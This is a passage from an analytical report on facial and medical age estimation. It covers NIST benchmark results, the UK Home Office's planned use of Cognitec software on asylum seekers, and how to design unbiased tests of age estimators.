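These errors are less impressive than they look because the age range is so narrow. If ages were spread evenly from 18 to 24, estimating 21 for everyone would give an MAE of about 1.7 years. The comparison isn't fair, because an algorithm isn't given this age range. But it shows that an error of 1.9 years leaves a good deal of confusion between 18-year-olds and 24-year-olds.

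Progress on Challenge 25 has been faster. Among the first six algorithms, Incode's had the lowest false positive rate for 17-year-olds, 4.7% averaged over the 12 groups. By August 2025 the lowest rate was 1.9%, from Idemia. *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*, an article in the trade publication Biometric Update, reports a lowest rate of 1.7%, plus or minus 1.0 points, in May 2026, from the German company Dermalog. If this is the same 12-group average, as its size suggests, the gain since August 2025 is well within the margin of error.

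A new version isn't always better than the last. Dermalog's rate on this measure rose from 13.4% with its first algorithm to 15.2% with its second, before the much better result in 2026. Incode's rose from 4.7% to 5.3%.

### Region of birth and sex

The next table shows the percentage of 17-year-old men in the application photographs who passed Challenge 25, by region of birth. The Gini coefficient measures how much the six rates differ. It is the average difference between two regions' rates, divided by twice the average rate.

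| Algorithm | East Africa | West Africa | Eastern Europe | East Asia | South-East Asia | South Asia | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurotechnology-000 | 76 | 84 | 6 | 36 | 28 | 20 | 0.45 |
| Neurotechnology-001 | 12 | 10 | 6 | 37 | 26 | 20 | 0.38 |
| Hzailu-001 | 55 | 67 | 44 | 34 | 53 | 68 | 0.15 |
| Regula-000 | 0.3 | 3 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.66 |
| Idemia-002 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.75 |

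Neurotechnology's first algorithm passed 84% of West African 17-year-olds and 6% of East European 17-year-olds. Its second algorithm lowered the West African rate to 10% but left the East Asian rate unchanged, so a developer can reduce errors for one group without reducing them for another.

The Gini coefficient is a poor guide to which algorithm works best across groups, and the error rate in the worst-served group is more informative. Hzailu's algorithm has a far lower coefficient than Idemia's, which indicates more equal rates, although it passes at least a third of the minors from every region and Idemia's passes at most 3%. The coefficient depends only on the ratios between the groups' rates, so it can be low even when an algorithm has a high error rate in every group.

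The false positive rates of zero are also uncertain, although their published margin of error is zero. Across all 33 algorithms, the rates for East European men rise in steps, from 0.3% to 0.6%, 0.8% and 1.1%, which fits a group of about 360 photographs. Finding no false positives in 360 photographs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.8%.

Wrong birth dates could explain some of the regional differences. If some of the West Africans recorded as 17 were really older, every algorithm would seem to overestimate their ages. But most of Neurotechnology's 84% failure rate must come from its software, because Idemia's algorithm placed only 3% of the same group at 25 or above.

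In the application photographs of 14- to 17-year-olds, 30 of the 33 algorithms passed girls more often than boys under Challenge 25. Yoti's third version passed 5.6% of girls and 0.8% of boys. Cosmetics are one possible reason, but NIST doesn't measure their effect. The effects of sex and region can also combine. Among 17-year-olds, Innovatrics' second algorithm passed 17% of girls born in East Africa, 2% of East African boys, 2% of East European girls, and no East European boys. Regula's algorithm passed 7% of the East African girls, and Idemia's second algorithm passed 3%.

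Newer versions have narrowed some of these gaps. According to Biometric Update, Innovatrics' May 2026 algorithm brought the MAE for East Africans of both sexes below 3.5 years. Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut* reports that in February ROC's third algorithm had reached an MAE of 2.5 years for South Asian women, the lowest of any submission.

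Region of birth is a stand-in for appearance and ancestry. Someone of Indian descent born in Kenya counts as East African, and someone born in London to Nigerian parents doesn't count as West African. NIST's South Asia runs from Afghanistan to Myanmar. The six regions leave out Latin America, the Middle East, western Europe and southern Africa, so a good result in all six may not hold for people from those places. Hanaoka and colleagues chose not to estimate skin tone from the photographs, partly for technical reasons and partly because an algorithm may respond to many other features, such as the shape of the jaw or the eyebrows.

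### Cameras and image quality

Border photographs are the hardest for many algorithms. Their subjects often look away from the camera or have poor light on their faces, and the eyes are 38 pixels apart on average, compared with 69 in the visa photographs. In August 2025, 22 of the 33 algorithms had a higher MAE on border photographs than on application photographs, nine had a lower one and two had the same. Jumio's error was 3.4 years on application photographs and 5.6 on border photographs, even though its software had declined to process 4% of the border images. Innovatrics' second algorithm had nearly the same error on both, 2.3 years on application photographs and 2.4 on border photographs.

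Both sets draw on the same population, so the webcam and the way officers used it are the most likely causes of Jumio's loss. The large differences between algorithms suggest that a developer can make software much less sensitive to a poor camera. However, the comparison doesn't separate the effects of lighting, head position and resolution, and the two sets can't contain exactly the same people because they differ in size.

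The results on visa photographs are harder to interpret. An algorithm that appears to come from Brno University of Technology had an MAE of 2.8 years on mugshots and 10.5 years on visa photographs. If its visa errors had followed a bell curve centred on zero, the standard deviation of their sizes would have been about 7.9 years. It was only 4.2, and half the errors were larger than 10.9 years, so the algorithm must have been wrong by about a decade in the same direction for most people. The visa photographs come only from consulates in Mexico, and some are pictures of printed photographs. The cause could be the applicants' faces, the equipment or the prints. NIST's data can't separate these possibilities because no other set isolates people from Mexico.

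Biometric Update's *Latest NIST FATE sees two new algorithms, fresh focus on interocular distance* reports that in January 2026 NIST began to highlight the MAE at different distances between the eyes, measured in pixels on 917,582 mugshots. This tests resolution more directly than comparing two types of photograph, but it doesn't isolate resolution, since police forces with older cameras may also have different lighting and arrest different people. In the same update, Yoti's fourth algorithm had an MAE of 1.71 years for White men aged 18 to 30. Guessing 24 for everyone in that group would give an MAE of about 3.2 years.

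### Rankings and vendors' claims

The ranking of the algorithms changes with the weight given to each age, the people tested, the image resolution and the threshold, according to Singal (2026), in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case*. The August 2025 tables contain examples of most of these changes:

- ROC's second algorithm placed fewer 14-year-olds at 25 or above than the second one from the Czech Technical University, 0.4% against 1.3%. Among 20-year-olds it did worse, at 28% against 20%.
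- Neurotechnology's second algorithm passed 8% of East African girls aged 17 under Challenge 25 and Innovatrics' second passed 17%. For East Asian girls, the rates were 26% and 1.4%.
- With a challenge age of 22, Cyberlink's first algorithm passed 26% of minors and the Czech university's first passed 14%. With a challenge age of 25, the two were about level, at 5% and 7%.
- ROC's second algorithm had the fifth-lowest MAE on mugshots but came 19th on border photographs.

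There are so many rankings that several companies can truthfully claim first place at once. In March 2025, Innovatrics announced that it ranked first for MAE in "all three categories evaluated by NIST" (application, border and mugshot photographs). The announcement left out NIST's visa photographs. On those, the company's first algorithm had an MAE of 3.2 years for people aged 18 to 24, behind Idemia's 2.8.

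Cognitec's *News, Announcements and Events* (2025) claims that its algorithm had the best average rank and the lowest average MAE across both sexes and all six regions in August 2025. That may well have been true of that average, but in NIST's tables from the end of that month, the algorithm came fourth on Challenge 25 for 17-year-olds, at 2.7%, and its MAE on mugshots was 2.4 years, compared with 1.9 for Innovatrics. By September, Biometric Update's *Regula tops NIST facial age estimation benchmark in first appearance* ranked Regula first for MAE across regions and Cognitec fourth. Only Regula, Cyberlink and Youverse had entered new algorithms in between, but Idemia and Nominder, whose results were already public, also ranked above Cognitec, so the two rankings must have used different averages.

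ROC (2026) claims that the algorithm it submitted in February 2026 ranks first for mugshots and for 13- to 16-year-olds. Its previous algorithm ranked 19th on border photographs, which is a reason to ask for the new one's results on webcam images before relying on it for a website.

### Selfies and repeated attempts

None of the four sets consists of phone selfies, which are what many websites run these algorithms on. Mugshots may be the closest match, but police photographers control the pose and lighting, unlike a teenager taking a selfie in a dark bedroom. Some of the border photographs are poorly lit, but they lack the wide-angle distortion of a phone held at arm's length. NIST also does not test disguises or repeated attempts.

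Repeat attempts matter because estimates for the same person vary between photographs. Hanaoka and colleagues ran the algorithms on 1,991 self-portraits by the artist Noah Kalina, who has photographed himself almost every day since 2000 in nearly the same pose. The average change in estimated age from one day to the next was between 0.95 and 3.10 years, depending on the algorithm, when it should have been 1/365 of a year. The algorithm with the smallest daily change also had the largest error, 10.8 years.

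A typical daily change of 1.5 years corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.3 years for a single photograph. Suppose a 17-year-old's estimates follow a bell curve with this standard deviation and an average of 23. A single photograph would then have about a 7% chance of being estimated at 25 or older. If a website allowed five independent attempts, the 17-year-old would have about a 29% chance of reaching 25 at least once. NIST's false positive rates, which are based on single photographs, would understate the number of minors who get past such a site's age check.

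## The UK plan to estimate asylum seekers' ages from photographs

The UK's interior ministry, the Home Office, plans to start using facial age estimation in 2027 on asylum seekers who say they are under 18 but have no documents to prove it. The algorithm will come from Cognitec, a Dresden company whose software NIST has tested. An overestimate has more serious consequences at a border than on a website, where it may let a teenager see something meant for adults. According to *Asylum by Algorithm*, an investigation by Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom in the Netherlands, children whom the Home Office wrongly treats as adults may have to share a bedroom with adults they don't know, and they can face detention and forced removal.

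### Whom officers would photograph

The Home Office guide *Facial age estimation* (29 May 2026) describes the procedure. Immigration officers meet new arrivals, often just after they have crossed in a small boat, and in many cases have no reason to doubt the age a person gives. If they do doubt it, they make an initial age decision. They treat the person as an adult without further inquiry only if two officers independently judge that the person's appearance and demeanour "very strongly suggest" someone "significantly over 18". They treat anyone else whose age is in doubt as a child and refer them to a local authority, where social workers often carry out a longer assessment.

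Officers would use the software when making the initial age decision. It would estimate a person's age within seconds from a photograph alone, and the officer would compare this estimate with their own judgement. Officers would not use it on anyone they already accept as a child. The Home Office has dropped its earlier plans for X-rays and MRI scans, which it considers slower and far more expensive.

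The guide does not state what threshold officers would use or how much weight they should give the estimate. It mentions that shops often use a challenge age of 25, and says the software could allow a margin of error similar to the officers' own.

The software may be less accurate when it is used only in doubtful cases. Most of the children in these cases look old for their age to an officer, and a network given photographs of the same faces will probably overestimate many of their ages too. Error rates measured on all 16-year-olds may therefore be lower than the rate among the 16-year-olds whom officers would photograph. For the same reason, the software's estimate isn't fully independent of the officer's.

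### The timetable up to December 2026

When ministers announced the plan in July 2025, they hoped to integrate the software into age assessments during 2026, according to a UK Parliament statement. Choosing a supplier took longer than planned. In *Asylum*, a minister's written answer, Hanson (2026) blamed the delay on a longer testing and evaluation phase. On 28 May 2026, the Home Office awarded a three-year contract worth £322,000 to Cognitec and the IT company Akhter Computers. The immigration-law information service EIN, citing the BBC, reports that a trial on live asylum cases should take place in 2027 at the Western Jet Foil processing centre in Dover, before a wider rollout mid-year.

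The timetable had not changed by 2 November, when Jha (2026) analysed the plan for the Refugee Law Initiative in *Classified Before Heard*. No lawsuit over the software seems to have become public by early December. The UK Supreme Court upheld the two-officer policy in 2021, and held that people should challenge wrong decisions individually rather than challenge the whole policy. Jha explains that a young person has no right of appeal against an initial age decision, so can challenge it only through judicial review.

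### The leaked Home Office test

The Home Office tested seven commercial algorithms in April 2025 but refused a freedom of information request for the results, saying it needed a "safe space" for debate. Lighthouse Reports obtained a leaked copy and gives the main findings in *Using a leaked report and NIST data to audit facial age estimation*. The Independent's *Home Office knew AI age checks for migrant children were flawed* (2026) gives more details.

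The test used about 2.5 million images. The leaked report mainly discusses the best-performing algorithm but does not name its supplier. The Home Office has confirmed that Cognitec's algorithm was among the seven tested, but it is unclear whether it performed best. The Home Office also says the report's conclusions do not relate to its active procurement from any supplier.

On average, the best algorithm estimated 17-year-olds to be over 18. One in 20 of its estimates for people aged 17.5 fell outside the range from 14 to 22.5. If the estimates follow a bell curve centred on the middle of that range, their average is 18.25 years and their standard deviation is about 2.2 years. The algorithm would then estimate about 55% of people aged 17.5 to be 18 or older.

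The age estimator was less accurate for females than for males. For males from sub-Saharan Africa, the average error was double that of other groups, and for sub-Saharan females under 18 it was 4.6 years. Lighthouse Reports and The Independent point out that a 14-year-old girl could therefore be judged an adult. This would be typical only if nearly all errors were overestimates and were as large at 14 as at other ages.

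An average error of 4.6 years is very poor, whatever the direction of the errors. If the girls' ages were spread evenly from birth to 18, guessing "nine" for every girl would give an average error of 4.5 years. If most of the girls were teenagers, always guessing the middle of their age range would give an even smaller error.

### How far the images resemble those of new arrivals

Most of the 2.5 million images came from applications for visas and residence permits. These applicants generally have passports that document their ages, and they can prepare for the photograph. People who have just crossed the Channel may be exhausted, dehydrated or sunburnt, and officers photograph them under time pressure. The people and equipment in the test therefore differ from those in the planned use.

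A smaller subset showed asylum seekers. About 500 people had photographs from their first encounter with officials, when most disputes about age arise. The Home Office found that these photographs were "routinely worse" in quality than photographs taken of the same people months later.

Comparing two photographs of the same person removes differences in ancestry and in the long-term pace of ageing, but the person's health and the image quality both changed between the two dates. The Home Office's testers suspected that stress from the journey made the estimates less accurate, but they couldn't separate this from the effect of poor images. They could isolate the camera's effect by photographing new arrivals twice on the same day, once with the usual equipment and once in good light. A third photograph in good light some months later would show the effect of recovery.

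Five hundred people are also too few to give precise results for each sex, region and year of age. Lighthouse Reports does not say how the Home Office established their true ages, which is difficult for people without papers. If the Home Office used social workers' assessments, the measured error would include the social workers' mistakes.

The weak results for sub-Saharan Africans matter because so many disputed cases involve them. The Independent reports that 2,331 people from the region had an age assessment raised in 2025, up from 163 in 2015. They made up 36% of the 2025 total. Eritreans and Sudanese have become the two largest nationalities on the small boats, ahead of Afghans and Iranians.

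### Cognitec's results on NIST's photographs

Lighthouse Reports also analysed NIST's public results for the algorithm that Cognitec submitted on 30 April 2026. For each set of photographs, NIST plots the share of 16-year-olds whose estimated age is at or above each possible threshold. Lighthouse Reports extracted the numbers behind these curves from the web page's code. The value at a threshold of 18 is the false-adult rate for 16-year-olds. The difference between the values at neighbouring thresholds is the share estimated to be each age. For example, if 70% of 16-year-olds are estimated to be at least 17 and 60% are estimated to be at least 18, then 10% are estimated to be 17.

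At a threshold of 18, Cognitec's algorithm classified more than a third of 16-year-olds as adults in the application photographs and nearly 70% in the border photographs. The Independent describes the application photographs as coming from visa applications, but NIST's visa photographs are a separate set.

As with Jumio's algorithm, equipment and handling probably explain most of the difference between the two results. Extra noise alone could not have caused this difference, because noise spreads estimates out on both sides of the middle value. It can raise a share of one third towards a half but not beyond. The border images must also have raised the algorithm's age estimates overall. If the estimates had a standard deviation of 2.2 years, as in the Home Office test, their average would have to rise by about two years to produce the difference.

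The effect of the camera seems to depend on sex. Girls were more likely than boys to be judged adults from the application photographs, but less likely from the border photographs. A correction fitted to one camera and applied equally to both sexes could therefore leave one sex with too many errors. A constant shift of two years, by contrast, would be easy to correct with a local sample.

Cognitec's algorithm judged more than half of West African 16-year-olds to be adults, compared with less than a quarter of East Europeans. Lighthouse Reports describes this as a result across all four sets of photographs. The evidence can't be equally strong in each, because one set was collected only at consulates in Mexico and is unlikely to contain many West Africans or East Europeans.

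The West African figure is also an imperfect guide to errors on people who cross the Channel. NIST counts Sudan as part of East Africa, and several algorithms made far fewer errors on East African men than on West African men. NIST's list of countries for the six regions does not include Eritrea or Iran. The Home Office's guide lists Western Europe and Central America among the regions that NIST's photographs represent, but NIST gives no regional results for either.

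The analysis is also limited because NIST publishes these curves only for people aged 16 and 25. They don't show how the algorithm performs on 17-year-olds, who would be harder to classify, or on adults aged 18 to 24. The Home Office may also use a different version of the software. Finally, the rates of one third and 70% apply only if officers follow the algorithm at a threshold of 18. The Home Office has not proposed this, and that threshold would be a strange choice, since officers are supposed to look for people "significantly over 18".

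### Raising the threshold from 18 to 20

A higher threshold protects more children but classifies more adults as minors, as with the minimum ages calculated from dental X-rays. Based on the bell curve described above for the Home Office test, 55% of people aged 17.5 would have an estimated age over 18, about 21% over 20 and 0.1% over 25. The leaked report warned that a threshold of 25 would classify a "large" number of adults as minors.

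A single threshold protects groups unequally if the algorithm overestimates their ages by different amounts. Lighthouse Reports found that a West African 16-year-old was more than twice as likely as an East European one to be judged an adult at a threshold of 18, and more than ten times as likely at 24. Lighthouse Reports gives no rates for a threshold of 20, so the next table uses two invented groups that fit these findings. The algorithm overestimates ages by 2.2 years on average in group A and by 0.4 years in group B. In both groups, the estimates for people of the same age follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.2 years.

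| Threshold | 16-year-olds judged adults, A | 16-year-olds judged adults, B | 20-year-olds judged minors, A | 20-year-olds judged minors, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 54% | 23% | 3% | 14% |
| 20 | 21% | 5% | 16% | 43% |
| 22 | 4% | 0.5% | 46% | 77% |
| 24 | 0.4% | 0.03% | 79% | 95% |

Raising the threshold from 18 to 20 prevents 33 in every 100 of group A's 16-year-olds from being misclassified as adults, and 18 in every 100 of group B's. But group A's 16-year-olds are then only about as well protected as group B's were at a threshold of 18. Group A would need a threshold of 21.8 to match the 5% misclassification rate that group B has at 20, because the two groups' average errors differ by 1.8 years. Officers would then have to apply different rules according to where a person comes from, which may be in dispute. Adults are also affected unequally, since a threshold of 20 classifies 43%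 of group B's 20-year-olds as minors but only 16% of group A's.

A higher threshold increases the relative disparity, as Lighthouse Reports stresses, but it narrows the gap in percentage points. In the table, group A's false-adult rate is 2.3 times group B's at a threshold of 18, about four times at 20 and about 15 times at 24, while the gap falls from 30 points to 16 and then to 0.4. A higher threshold would therefore keep many group A children from being misclassified as adults, and the growing ratio alone would be a bad reason to reject it.

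The two kinds of error also have different consequences. If officers treat an adult as a child, social workers may still assess the person's age, but the adult may meanwhile live or study among children, a risk the Home Office emphasises. If officers treat a child as an adult, the child enters the adult asylum system and may have to go to court to get out.

### The dispute over the officer's role

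The Home Office told Lighthouse Reports that the software is an "assistive tool" that does not replace or overrule human judgement, and that officers will always treat a person whose age is uncertain as a child until a further assessment. The minister responsible also said in a written answer, *Age Assurance* (Norris, 2026), that trained staff will always make the final decision.

How much protection this gives depends on what officers may do with an estimate. If they had to treat a person as a child when the estimate was low, and ignore high estimates, the software could only reduce the number of children judged to be adults, however inaccurate it was. If a high estimate could settle an officer's doubts, that number could rise despite the promise about uncertain cases, because the officer would no longer feel uncertain. The guide doesn't rule out either use, and it lists "greater confidence"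 for front-line staff among the benefits.

Human Rights Watch expects officers to trust the computer over their own judgement, a tendency known as automation bias. In *The UK's Discriminatory AI Experiment on Child Refugees*, it argues that such tools often begin as advice and become authoritative as their use expands, and that other governments may copy the UK. Jha is more concerned that the estimate would come before a social worker or, usually, a lawyer is involved. Calling the software assistive also leaves it outside most of the rules for high-risk AI.

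Human Rights Watch and the legal campaign group Foxglove also organised an open letter, published in Human Rights Watch's *UK* (2026), in which 63 organisations call on the Home Office to halt the plan. The letter objects to the bias against women and people of colour, and quotes the Home Office's own figure for the best systems' error around ages 16 to 18, which is about 2.5 years. It also says that trauma, malnutrition and exposure to salt water can make children look older.

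The letter argues that the software could be accurate for these children only if its developers had trained it on photographs of them, and that the developers could not have obtained those photographs lawfully. The first claim is too strong, because a model can work on people who supplied no training data, as the ultrasound network did in Nairobi. But the Home Office can't know whether this software works on asylum-seeking children without testing it on them, which would also require their photographs and raise similar questions about consent.

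The groups' demand for evidence is harder to dismiss. The Home Office says extensive testing has shown "promising performance and accuracy", but it has not published the results. In October, Foxglove was still urging the public, in *Email Shabana Mahmood* (2026), to ask the Home Secretary for the official impact assessments. The Home Office has commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, to review the test and trial reports independently. The review could find faults in the analysis, but it can't supply results for people the tests left out.

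Two former scientific advisers have also criticised the process. The Home Office disbanded its advisory committee on age estimation in July 2025, days before it announced the plan. Tim Cole, a medical statistician who sat on the committee, told The Independent that the department knows the technology is "hideously inaccurate" and that officials turned down an offer to review their test. Denise Syndercombe-Court, a forensic geneticist, had seen no evidence that the technology would be fair and proportionate, though she did not object to it in principle. The Home Office replied that facial age estimation requires different kinds of expertise.

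Cognitec declined to discuss the Home Office project. In Biometric Update's *From phrenology to performance data, UK immigration age estimation debate intensifies*, the company responds that every algorithm in NIST's tests shows demographic differences, that the causes are complex and often involve image quality, and that its own algorithm has low bias compared with others of similar accuracy. It says it is changing its training and test data to reduce the bias.

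The claim about low bias has some support. According to Biometric Update, an earlier Cognitec algorithm ranked second in January 2026 for average error across NIST's regions. But an algorithm can rank well and still misclassify more than half of West African 16-year-olds as adults. Image quality is a good explanation for the gap between border and application photographs, but a weaker one for the gap between regions, because the immigration offices photographed everyone to the same standard. The same lighting may still suit some skin tones better than others.

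### How often officers are wrong

The software could still be an improvement if officers do worse without it, and their record is poor. Jha reports that the independent inspector of borders and immigration examined 100 initial age decisions from 2023–24. In this sample, local authorities later decided the cases of 29 people whom the Home Office had treated as adults, and found that 22 were children. People with a strong claim to be children are more likely to have their cases reopened, so the error rate across all decisions to treat someone as an adult may be lower.

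The Helen Bamber Foundation, a refugee charity, reported a larger count. It found that officials had placed at least 755 children in adult accommodation or detention in 2025 after judging them to be adults at the border, according to The Independent's *Home Office wrongly assesses hundreds of migrant children as adults* (2026). FeedBagel's *UK Home Office to use AI facial scanning for age verification*, a repost of a radio station's report, reports 6,420 initial age assessments in the year to March 2026 and says 43% of the people assessed were found to be adults.

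These figures allow a rough estimate of the officers' false-adult rate. The other 57% come to about 3,660 people. If all of them were children and they did not include the 755, officers wrongly judged 755 of about 4,400 children to be adults, or one in six. If the 3,660 include the 755, the rate is one in five. The true rate could be higher, because some misjudged children never have their cases reopened and some of the 57% may be adults. The two counts also cover slightly different periods, and the second comes from a weak source.

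At a threshold of 18, Cognitec's algorithm looks worse than the officers, as it classified more than one in three 16-year-olds as adults even on good photographs. But the comparison is unfair to both, because the officers' rate covers disputed cases of all ages and reflects a stricter standard than "over 18", while NIST's photographs show 16-year-olds in general. A higher threshold could bring the software's rate below the officers', but it would also classify more adults as minors, and there is no reliable figure for how often officers make that mistake.

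Dorling, writing for the Helen Bamber Foundation, argues that AI can be even less accurate and more biased than people at judging age, with similar patterns of errors. If the patterns are similar, the software will tend to confirm officers' mistakes instead of catching them. The Home Office could check this by running the software on stored first-encounter photographs of people whose ages were later confirmed by reliable documents, then comparing its estimates with officers' decisions at the time. The most useful result would be the share of children wrongly judged to be adults whom the software placed below the threshold, since it could have helped those children.

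## Choosing the people and images for a test

The Home Office's stored first-encounter photographs would make a useful test set because they show the kind of people officers would assess, taken with the cameras officers use. Many tests of age estimators instead use whatever images are easy to obtain, such as a public collection or a nearby hospital's archive. A tester who starts from the intended use can work through five steps in order:

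1. Define the intended use: whom the users will assess, at what ages, with which machines and operators, and what they will decide from the estimate.
2. List the groups and devices that the test must include, and set a minimum number of people for each.
3. Put all images of one person on the same side of the split between training and test data.
4. Hold out whole sites and whole populations, so that none of their images play a part in training or tuning.
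5. Fix the model, including the preparation of the images, the age threshold and the rule for rejecting poor images. Record the version, then run it on the test images once.

The intended use determines which failures matter. Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, distinguish between a model used in the hospitals that supplied its training data and one used elsewhere. In the original hospitals, large errors on unusual outside patients are less worrying, because staff can flag the few who turn up. A model used elsewhere has to work for those patients too. For example, the Croatian software's errors on Greek nine-year-olds matter to a Greek clinic that treats children, but not to a dentist in Zagreb who assesses only adults.

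If an estimator will be used to decide whether someone is at least 18, the test groups should cover each year of age near 18 for each sex and each region of origin that users expect to encounter. A tester can recruit similar numbers from common and rare groups, then weight the results to match the local mix of groups. The images should include the blurred and badly positioned ones that a clinic produces, because a test without them understates the error in daily use.

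If a clinic plans to recalibrate the model, the tester also has to settle the recalibration before the test. The tester fits it on one group of local patients and then tests the recalibrated model on others.

### The same person in training and test data

Collections of face photographs often contain several pictures of each person. If a developer splits the pictures at random, the same people appear in both the training data and the test data. A network that recognises a face can then return the age it learned for that person, which will be nearly right if the pictures were taken at about the same time.

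In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Age Estimation*, Paplhám and Franc (2023) surveyed papers that used MORPH, the most popular image collection for comparing facial age estimators. Only about 10% of these papers ensured that no person appeared in both the training and test images. The researchers then compared eight training methods, using the same network design, the same images and splits without this overlap. When they pre-trained the networks on a large set of other photographs, none of the specialised methods was significantly better than a standard one, although published papers had reported steady gains for a decade.

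They attribute those gains to random splits or to tuning on the test data. Image resolution also rose over the same decade, so we can't tell from the published errors how much each of these contributed. The next table gives the lowest and highest MAE, in years, when Paplhám and Franc varied one thing at a time. CLAP2016 is a smaller and more varied collection.

| What varied | Trained on MORPH | Trained on CLAP2016 |
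|---|---|---|
| Training method | 2.78–2.83 | 4.13–4.65 |
| Alignment of the face | 2.78–2.81 | 4.49–4.68 |
| How much of the head is visible | 2.79–2.88 | 4.49–5.06 |
| Resolution, from 256 × 256 down to 64 × 64 pixels | 2.81–3.33 | 4.49–11.34 |
| Pre-training | 2.81–3.01 | 4.49–8.73 |
| Collection used for testing | 2.81–9.66 | 4.49–7.35 |

Resolution and pre-training mattered far more than the training method, while alignment made little difference. Comparing two age estimators is therefore fair only if both use the same split and images of the same quality. The last row shows the largest effect for MORPH. The network trained on it had an MAE of 2.81 years on new people from the same collection and 9.66 years on AgeDB's celebrities. Paplhám and Franc attribute this gap to the narrow range of people in MORPH, about 80% of whom are African American, but the two collections were also photographed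 differently.

Even if no person appears in both the training and test sets of a collection, people in the test set may appear in the pre-training data, so a tester should check that data too. Paplhám and Franc pre-trained on IMDB-WIKI, which consists of celebrity photographs, before testing on AgeDB, and some of the same celebrities may appear in both.

### Separating the people from the equipment

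To find out why a model does worse elsewhere, a tester can compare two populations on two machines. Each cell of the table below stands for the mean signed error for one combination of population and machine.

| | Machine that took the training images | New machine |
|---|---|---|
| Training population | A: the starting point, as in an internal test | B: B − A is the effect of the machine |
| New population | C: C − A is the effect of the people | D: the error a buyer elsewhere can expect; D − B − C + A is any extra effect of the combination |

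Suppose the mean signed error is 0.2 years in A, 1.0 in B, 0.7 in C and 2.5 in D. The new machine adds 0.8 years (B minus A) and the new population adds 0.5 (C minus A). If these effects added up, the error in D would be 1.5 years, so the remaining 1.0 comes from combining the new machine with the new population. The bone-age stress test found this kind of effect, with mild image changes raising the error only on outside images.

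An ordinary external validation fills only cells A and D. In this example, it would show a difference of 2.3 years but not its cause. If the reference label is an expert's reading, the same experts should read the images in all four cells.

The best way to fill B is to image the same people on both machines, as in the repeat brain scans. If the errors in each cell have a standard deviation of 1.4 years, comparing two separate groups of 100 people measures the machine's effect to within about 0.4 years. If the same 100 people are imaged on both machines, and the difference between a person's two estimates has a standard deviation of one year, the margin falls to 0.2 years.

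Yamashita, Yahata and colleagues (2019) used this design in *Harmonization of resting-state functional MRI data across multiple imaging sites* to study the strength of connections between brain regions. They scanned nine healthy men at 12 sites in Japan and combined the results with a database of patients and healthy volunteers from nine of those sites. The team used the nine men's scans to separate the effect of the machines from differences between the people at each site. The typical effect of the machine was 0.041 on their scale, compared with 0.027 for the difference between sites' healthy volunteers.

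The largest differences between machines came from a setting, the direction in which the scanner encodes position, and the next largest came from the manufacturer. Testers should therefore list each device's settings as well as its make and model.

Repeat scans are more useful for measuring a machine's effect than for removing it. Shou, Yamashita and colleagues (2025), in *Brain structure characteristics in children with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder*, scanned 14 adults on four machines and found significant differences between machines in the measured volume of 40 of 82 brain regions. They then corrected scans of children in two ways. A standard statistical method that uses no repeat scans removed about 45% of the differences between machines, but also a third of the differences between typically developing children at different sites. A correction based on the 14 adults left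 the differences between children almost unchanged but removed only 14% of the differences between machines. The adults' average age was 32, so their scans may not reliably show how the machines measure children's brains.

Testers can photograph a face twice or repeat an ultrasound scan, but they can't X-ray a child again just to compare machines. They can instead use X-rays from patients who were imaged on two different machines within a few weeks for medical reasons. They can also compare X-rays taken before and after a clinic replaces its machine, because the clinic's mix of patients probably changes little from one year to the next.

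Altering copies of stored images is cheaper than taking new ones, but this tests only the effects of changes the tester thought to make. For example, reducing the number of pixels imitates an old camera's resolution but not its lens or the lighting.

To fill C, a tester needs images of several populations taken on one machine. A hospital in a diverse city can provide these, or a team can carry one portable ultrasound probe to several countries. The hospital's patients all live in the same city, so a good result for children of West African descent in London may not hold for children who grow up in West Africa.

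### How many people each group needs

To measure a rate p to within a margin of d with 95% confidence, a tester needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/d²

people. For a false-adult rate of 10% and a margin of 3 percentage points, this is 3.84 × 0.09/0.0009, or about 384 minors. The number applies to each group separately, so a test covering both sexes in six regions needs about 4,600 minors. They should all be close to the threshold.

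| Aim | Minors needed in each group |
|---|---|
| Measure a rate of 10% to within 5 points | 138 |
| Measure it to within 3 points | 384 |
| Measure it to within 1 point | 3,457 |
| Have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 10% and 15% | about 680 |
| Rule out a rate above 1%, if the model makes no errors | about 300 |

Small samples can make a model look perfect. If a model's false-adult rate is p, the chance of finding no errors among 50 minors is (1 − p)⁵⁰. This chance is 5% when p is 5.8%, so a test with no errors among 50 minors is still compatible with a true rate of about 6%.

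These numbers are correct only if each person's error is independent of the others'. People from one clinic share its machine, staff and kind of patient, so their errors tend to be similar. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of people by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of people per clinic and r is the correlation between errors within a clinic. If r is only 0.02, 384 minors from four clinics count as 132 independent ones, and the margin of error grows from 3 points to 5. The same number from 16 clinics count as 263, with a margin of 3.6 points.

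Yamashita and colleagues provide some evidence for using many sites. Their data fitted the assumption that each site draws on a different subpopulation better than the assumption that all sites sample one population. If sites do draw on different subpopulations, recruiting more people at the same few sites would never make the sample representative. However, they could compare only six sites.

A small sample is especially risky for the minimum-age method when experts set the minimum at the age of the youngest person in a reference study who has reached a given stage, because adding people can lower that minimum but never raise it. In Wirtz, Smit and colleagues (2025), *The temporal course of third molar mineralization*, the minimum age of South African men with a fully formed lower left wisdom tooth was 17.9 years, while an earlier study in Botswana had found one in a male aged 15.7. Wirtz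 and colleagues advise against using their minimum ages in practice because other studies found lower ones. They also warn that a single misread tooth can make the minimum too low.

### Fifty images from the same clinic

Ocak, Çatak and colleagues (2026), in *A comparative analysis of YOLOv8 and nnU-Net v2 based pipelines*, estimated sex and age from the maxillary sinuses, the air spaces above the upper teeth. They trained and tested two programs on panoramic radiographs of 1,024 adults from a university in North Cyprus, with no patient in both the training and test sets. They then used 50 more radiographs for what they called external validation, and concluded that the results confirmed the programs' generalisability.

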